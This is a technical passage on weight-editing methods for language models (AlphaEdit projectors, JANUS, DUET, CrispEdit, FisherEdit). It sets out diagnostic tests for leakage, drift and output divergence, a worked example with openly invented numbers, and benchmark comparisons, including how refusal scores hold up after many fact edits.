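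The answers also have to be coherent before anyone can judge their safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 safety questions. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models answered the safety questions with a single letter or word. An automated judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. GuardSpace's news task also trains a model to give short labels, so the harm scores for that task may have the same problem.

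The conclusion can also depend on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. Without a projector, both 8-billion-parameter models ended with rates of harmful answers close to their starting rates.

### Refusals after thousands of fact edits

Refusals lasted for a while under AlphaEdit without any guarantee. Its K0 contains keys for Wikipedia facts, so its projector was not designed to protect refusals. Suresh and Hariharan tested refusals every 1,000 edits with XSTest, which requires a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3's score stayed steady until about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the three other models.

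The fall may not be a specific loss of refusals, since it coincided with Llama 3's collapse on BoolQ and the model's generated text was incoherent. The other models' scores barely changed over most of the run, which could mean that they treated both kinds of request alike. Reporting the two kinds separately and checking the answers for coherence would help show whether a model had lost its refusals but could still give usable answers to both kinds, or was too badly damaged to give usable answers to either.

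## Testing an edited model and deciding what to change

A low specificity score shows that an edited model has lost protected behavior, but not why. The cause could be a loose threshold, drift between layers or a narrow set of stored prompts, and each needs a different repair. The tests below start with single matrices and end with whole answers, so the first bad result is usually close to the cause.

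### Preparation

The tests need the original weights, each layer's K0K0ᵀ, and each edited layer's total change since the original model, which is what ΔP means in these tests. A developer can use these changes to build one model with all of them and, for each edited layer, a model with only that layer's change.

The prompts should include several hundred whose keys are in K0, a similar number whose keys were held out of K0, and some that test the edited facts. Running the original model twice with different batch sizes shows how much of each measurement is numerical noise.

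Isolating the projector's contribution also requires a control model that gets the same edits in the same layers with the same λ, but with the identity matrix in place of P.

### Step 1: leakage on the stored inputs

For each edited layer, compute

‖ΔPK0‖ / ‖WK0‖,

which is the change in the layer's outputs on the stored keys relative to the outputs themselves. K0K0ᵀ is enough for this, because ‖WK0‖² = tr(WK0K0ᵀWᵀ) and the numerator has the same form.

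Leakage, ‖ΔPK0‖, can't exceed √τ‖ΔP‖ if leakage and τ use the same scaling of K0K0ᵀ and P has stayed fixed. A reading above that limit points to a mistake in the code, such as multiplying Δ by P on the wrong side. If the reading is high but within the limit, comparing ‖ΔPK0‖/‖ΔP‖ with √τ shows why. A ratio close to √τ means the update lies mostly in directions whose eigenvalues are just under the threshold, while a much smaller ratio means leakage is high because the update is large.

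The same calculation on held-out keys shows whether the stored sample is broad enough.

### Step 2: drift at each layer

Running the same prompts through the original and edited models, and recording the key at the same token in both, shows how far each layer's inputs have drifted. If the original key is k and the edited model's key is k + d, the relative drift is ‖d‖/‖k‖ and the free share is ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖². The first edited layer should show no drift because nothing before it has changed. If it shows any, the recordings don't line up or some other parameter has changed.

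When a projector is close to the identity, almost any vector has a free share near 100%, so a high share doesn't prove that drift does harm. Computing ‖ΔPd‖/‖Wk‖ as well helps, because it measures how much the update adds to the layer's output due to the shift in input, relative to the size of Wk.

In a related measurement on Olmo-3-7B, Yang and colleagues plotted how far each edit moved the hidden state on the edited prompt against how far it moved the hidden states on ten neighboring prompts, on average. An edit has to change the hidden state on the edited prompt but should leave the neighbors' unchanged. At layer 4, their own editor moved the neighbors' hidden states clearly less than AlphaEdit did, but the difference was smaller at layer 8. They attribute this to the changes that layer 8 receives from earlier edited layers.

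### Step 3: divergence of the output

On protected prompts, compare the two models' probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the original model's probability for each token and q is the edited model's. It is zero when the two agree completely. If the probabilities of two candidate tokens go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037, although the top answer is still the same. Report the average, the worst few percent of prompts, and how often the top token changes, since an average can hide a few badly damaged facts.

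High divergence despite low leakage and drift suggests that later layers amplify a small change, or that the edit acts at tokens nobody measured. If leakage is high but divergence is low, the change has little effect on the later layers' output, and those prompts need no repair.

### Step 4: the cross-layer part

Let z₀ be the original model's logits for a prompt, z_all those of the fully edited model, and z_l those of the model with only layer l changed. The cross-layer part is

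c = (z_all − z₀) − Σ (z_l − z₀).

If the length of c is large relative to that of the full change, z_all − z₀, the updates interact. Adding the updates one layer at a time shows where c first becomes large.

Logits suit this test better than KL divergences, which aren't additive even when the edits don't interact. Two small, equal logit changes together produce about four times the divergence of one alone.

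### Step 5: new wording and new contexts

The output test should also include three variants of each protected question: one reworded, one placed after an unrelated paragraph, and one placed after a sentence about an edited subject. Each comparison should always use the same version of the prompt for both models, because new words change the original model's answer too.

The first edited layer helps locate the cause of a failure because it receives the same key in the original and edited models. If ‖ΔPk‖ is large for the new keys at that layer, K0 lacks keys from prompts of that kind. If it is small but answers change whenever an edited subject appears earlier in the text, attention is probably carrying the edit's effect to those answers.

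### Step 6: generated text

Testers should have the original and edited models write complete answers, always choosing the most likely token. They should record where the answers first differ, whether they still mean the same thing, and whether the edited model's text is coherent. If the answer probabilities are good but the text is bad, this suggests that only the opening tokens are safe, or that the edit has damaged the model more generally.

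In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) give an example of faulty text that a probability test could miss. They used Adam-NSCL to change a bird's conservation status to "endangered species" in Llama 3. When asked about the bird, the model gave the new answer and then repeated it over and over.

The wording around the question also affects test results. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer 70.1% of the time when a short instruction to answer came before the question, but only 48.1% of the time when the prompt contained only the question. Tests should therefore use the prompt format that people will use.

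### Step 7: repeats at fixed edit counts

A tester can save the model after, say, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edits, and run every test on each copy. Scoring the first 100 edits separately shows whether later ones erase them. If leakage grows in proportion to ‖ΔP‖, the accumulated update is the problem. If leakage stays low while the cross-layer part grows, the stored keys at later layers are probably out of date.

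Judging small differences between editors requires at least three runs, each with the edits in a different order. In single runs on Llama 3, Yang and colleagues' editor had a specificity of 75.68%, compared with 73.25% for AlphaEdit. Over three shuffled runs, the averages were 73.91% and 73.75%, so the advantage almost disappeared.

### A worked example with invented readings

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has made 1,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of a model and tests it on 500 stored prompts. The free share of the drift is about 98% at every layer after the first. The other readings inside the network are:

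| Layer | Leakage (%) | Drift (%) | Output change from the update acting on drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 15 | 4.1 |

The output tests give:

| Reading | Projector on | Projector off, same λ |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Top token changed (%) | 8 | 9 |
| Length of the full logit change | 5.0 | 5.3 |
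| Length of the cross-layer part | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Top token changed after rewording (%) | 11 | 12 |
| Top token changed after an unrelated paragraph (%) | 12 | 13 |
| Top token changed after a sentence about an edited subject (%) | 31 | 32 |
| Generated answers with a new meaning (%) | 12 | 13 |

After only 100 edits, the full logit change was 0.25 and the cross-layer part 0.04.

Leakage is below 1% everywhere, so the threshold is not the main problem. At layer 8, the update acting on drift changes the output about seven times as much as leakage does. The cross-layer part has also grown from 16% to 72% of the length of the full change, as we would expect from a product of two growing updates.

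The control suggests that rebuilding the later projectors, the usual remedy for outdated keys, would do little here. With 500 prompts, the standard error on a score of 8% is about 1.2 points, so the edited model and the one without a projector do not clearly differ. New projectors with the same τ would probably block just as few directions. A better first step is to edit two layers instead of five and repeat the tests. If the cross-layer part shrinks but the answers still change as often, the diagnosis was wrong.

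The 31% has a different cause, since an unrelated paragraph does much less harm than a sentence about an edited subject. Editing fewer layers may not help, because the edit still has to change the vector at the subject's last token.

### From symptom to repair

The table lists the first repair to try for each symptom. It's best to make one change at a time and rerun all the tests after each one, because a repair for one fault can make another worse.

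| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage above √τ‖ΔP‖ | Mistake in the projector or its scaling | Correct the code before running other tests |
| High leakage from an update of normal size | Update lies just under the threshold | Lower τ, or restore the penalty on K0 |
| High leakage from a very large update | Too little regularization, or conflicting edits | Raise λ, then add a history term or use batch-equivalent editing |
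| Low leakage on K0 but high leakage on held-out keys | Stored sample too narrow | Store more varied prompts |
| Drift at the first edited layer | Misaligned recordings or another changed parameter | Align the tokens, then freeze or constrain the parameter |
| Large cross-layer part | Updates acting on moved inputs | Edit fewer layers, or rebuild each later projector from current keys |
| Old answers stable but new facts weak | Missed targets, or too little of the new key left by P | Refresh the targets, or raise τ and restore the penalty on K0 |
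| Failures only when an edited subject is in the context | Attention carrying the edit | Penalize attention drift during the target search |
| Good first tokens but changed answers later | Answer tokens missing from K0 | Store keys from the original model's full answers |
| Same results with the projector on and off | Another part of the method is doing the work | Tune λ, or constrain the output directly |

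### Jacobian null spaces: JANUS and DUET

Constraining the model's output directly means limiting how much its loss or probabilities change on protected data. A layer's output can then change, as long as this has little effect on the model's final output.

*Past, Future, All at Once* does this with JANUS, which corrects a model after fine-tuning. For each linear layer, it computes the gradient of the loss on each of m old examples and stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian. If u is the layer's total update written as one long vector, the corrected update is

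u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Ju.

This update is orthogonal to every stored gradient. Each layer's change has zero first-order effect on the loss of each old example, so the sum of these effects is also zero.

JANUS uses 256 examples, so it removes at most 256 of the roughly 59 million directions in which the weights of a Llama 3 down-projection can move. AlphaEdit removes 4,096 of these weight directions for every input direction it protects, one for each output of the matrix. But JANUS protects less, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. If that probability stays at 60% while the remaining 40% moves from one wrong answer to another, the loss doesn't change.

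The protection also holds only near the weights where JANUS computed the gradients, so JANUS moves the weights part of the way, recomputes J and repeats. After Llama 3 was trained on math with LoRA, its average score on three knowledge tests was 69% of the original model's with a single projection and 90% with repeated projection.

Correcting a 7-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour on one A100 GPU. JANUS never has to write out J, because the gradient for a linear layer is a sum over tokens of an error vector times the layer's input. Products between gradients therefore reduce to products between much shorter vectors.

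The 256 examples came from NQ Open, one of the three knowledge tests, and that test recovered best. These are averages over three runs:

| Test | Original Llama 3 | After LoRA on math | After JANUS | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 21.86 | 7.90 | 20.53 | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 61.66 | 54.66 | 58.49 | 55% |
| WebQS | 9.94 | 4.60 | 7.20 | 49% |

The correction thus carries over only partly to other questions. It barely reduced accuracy in math, from 75.49% to 75.44% on one test. The correction was not compared with AlphaEdit.

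DUET, Tan and colleagues' method, builds on JANUS by also protecting the new task. It starts with two copies of the model, one from before training and one from after. It moves the old copy toward the new one along directions that leave the old task's loss unchanged to first order, then moves the new copy toward the old one while protecting the new task's loss in the same way. DUET repeats these steps and keeps whichever copy has the lower combined loss.

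Tan and colleagues prove that a permitted step shortens the distance between the copies. They also conclude that the distance converges to zero, but this requires the part of the gap that permitted steps can change to stay above some fixed share of the gap's length. In their runs, that share was at least a tenth. With full steps, this guarantees a reduction of only 0.5% per step, although the actual distance fell much faster.

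JANUS chooses its step size using a cosine test of gradient directions, which can fail when some gradients are nearly redundant. In one such case, the average cosine stayed at 0.881 even for steps close to zero, below the required 0.95, so JANUS rejected every step. DUET instead compares only the directions with substantial energy.

The tests of DUET cover image classifiers, again without AlphaEdit. The table gives the final accuracy over all tasks, in percent:

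| Benchmark | JANUS, with the corrected step test | InfLoRA | DUET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.41 | 86.33 | 87.18 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.83 | 73.96 | 75.48 |
| DomainNet | 72.12 | 72.97 | 73.32 |

InfLoRA, which constrains updates using each layer's old inputs, beat JANUS on all three benchmarks, so a looser constraint is not automatically better. The amount of stored data may matter as much, since InfLoRA computes its input statistics from each task's full training set, whereas JANUS and DUET save 128 to 512 examples per task.

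### Curvature-based projection: CrispEdit

First-order protection leaves out curvature, which determines how quickly the damage grows as an update gets larger. CrispEdit allows an update u only in directions where the second-order damage is small. It approximates this damage as

½uᵀGu, with G the average of J_outᵀ H J_out over the protected examples.

The rows of J_out are gradients of the model's outputs, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The formula measures the Bregman divergence, which is the change in the loss minus its first-order part. Because that part is subtracted, CrispEdit can be used on models that haven't reached a minimum of the loss. For a language model's usual loss, the Bregman divergence equals the KL divergence between the original and edited probabilities. CrispEdit therefore limits an approximation of the quantity measured in the output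 test above.

G is far too large to store, so Ikram and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of G with two small matrices. One is the average of kkᵀ over the layer's keys, and the other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If their eigenvectors are the columns of U_in and U_out, the projection of a gradient Q is

U_out((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ.

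M is 1 where the product of an input and an output eigenvalue is below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose the input eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, the output eigenvalues are 5 and 0.01, and the threshold is 1. Only the pair whose product is 50 is blocked. With the same threshold on inputs alone, AlphaEdit would block the strong input direction for both outputs, although a change in the second output hardly matters.

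Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every update in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of G. This is because an update that doesn't change the layer's output can't change the model's output. The theorem doesn't show which method works better in practice, because both use approximate null spaces and AlphaEdit's projector removes very few directions.

They compared the two on Llama 3 with 3,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of generated answers that a language model judged correct, with and without an instruction to answer placed before the question. The unedited model scored 69.5% on MMLU and 73.5% on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

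| Test set | Editor | With instruction | Question alone | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit, all at once | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit, in batches | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 44 min |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 5 h 56 min |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit, all at once | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 3 min |
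| CounterFact | CrispEdit, in batches | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 35 min |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 7 h 37 min |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit, all at once | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 6 min |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit, in batches | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 39 min |

CrispEdit preserves general abilities far better than AlphaEdit. Each general test used 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3 points, but AlphaEdit's scores drop by much more than that.

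The results for the edits themselves are mixed. Ikram and colleagues write that CrispEdit consistently edits best, but AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit when the prompt contained only the question. AlphaEdit also edits in batches, and it beat the batch version of CrispEdit on those two datasets in both formats. The comparison doesn't cover neighboring facts, which AlphaEdit's projector is meant to protect.

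We also can't attribute the better preservation to curvature alone, because CrispEdit fine-tunes layers 19 to 23, while AlphaEdit normally uses its closed-form formula on layers 4 to 8. A smaller experiment by Ikram and colleagues better isolates the effect of the constraint. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and then on clothing, using either curvature or old inputs to build the projector. Curvature gave the better trade-off between the two tasks. They recomputed the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

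### A penalty for each weight: FisherEdit

FisherEdit, the editor of Yang and colleagues, approximates the same KL divergence more coarsely and uses a penalty instead of a projector. It minimizes

‖ΔK1 − R‖² + ‖ΔKp‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to one weight, computed on 1,000 MMLU questions. A weight that strongly affects those answers is therefore expensive to change, but no direction is blocked completely. Each row of the update has its own closed form,

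δᵢ = rᵢK1ᵀ(K1K1ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹,

where rᵢ is row i of R and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding row i of F.

The penalty treats weights as independent, even within a layer. Suppose a row has two weights with F = 1 and the key is (1, 1). Changing the weights by (c, −c) leaves the output unchanged, while changing them by (c, c) shifts it by 2c, but the penalty is 2λc² in both cases. A projector built from that key would allow the first change and block the second.

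FisherEdit improves modestly on AlphaEdit. Its average score across efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity was higher than that of AlphaEdit at its best λ by 0.29 points on Llama 3, 1.89 on Qwen2.5 and 0.98 on Olmo-3. Most of the gain was on paraphrases, where FisherEdit averaged 92.68% and AlphaEdit 90.17% across the shuffled Llama 3 runs.

The saving in preparation time is clearer. Computing F took 18 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's statistics and projectors. Making 100 edits took longer, at 213 seconds instead of 196.

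### Which premises these methods still need

None of these methods removes the need for representative data, constraints on all the trained parameters, or statistics that match the current model:

| Method | What it approximately preserves | Protected data | How it keeps its statistics current |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | Loss, to first order | 256 old examples | Recomputes gradients between steps |
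| DUET | Loss on old and new tasks, to first order | 128 to 512 examples per task | Recomputes gradients between steps |
| CrispEdit | Output probabilities, to second order | Up to 10,000 Wikipedia samples in the main tests | Computes them once; the batch version adds statistics from each round of edits |
| FisherEdit | Output probabilities, to second order, one weight at a time | 1,000 MMLU questions | Computes them once |

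Keeping F fixed may be reasonable for short runs. After 1,000 edits, 72% to 75% of the weights that started in the most sensitive tenth were still in it, and updating F after every batch slightly lowered the scores. JANUS corrects only linear layers, so a developer who also trained normalization gains has to restore or constrain them separately.

All four methods can still miss interactions between layers. Suppose a network returns x + abx for an input x, where a is a weight in one layer, b is a weight in the next, and both start at zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so all the gradients and curvatures at the start are zero and neither weight looks risky. But changing both to 0.5 raises the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.25. JANUS and DUET can detect this only by recomputing the gradients after a partial step. Exact input projection would prevent it, because the first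 layer's stored key is 1 and the projector blocks any change to a.

The most important measurements for a model edited with one of these methods are the output divergence and the cross-layer part, taken on prompts that were not used to compute the constraint. High leakage on K0 is not a fault in itself, because the methods allow layer outputs to change.
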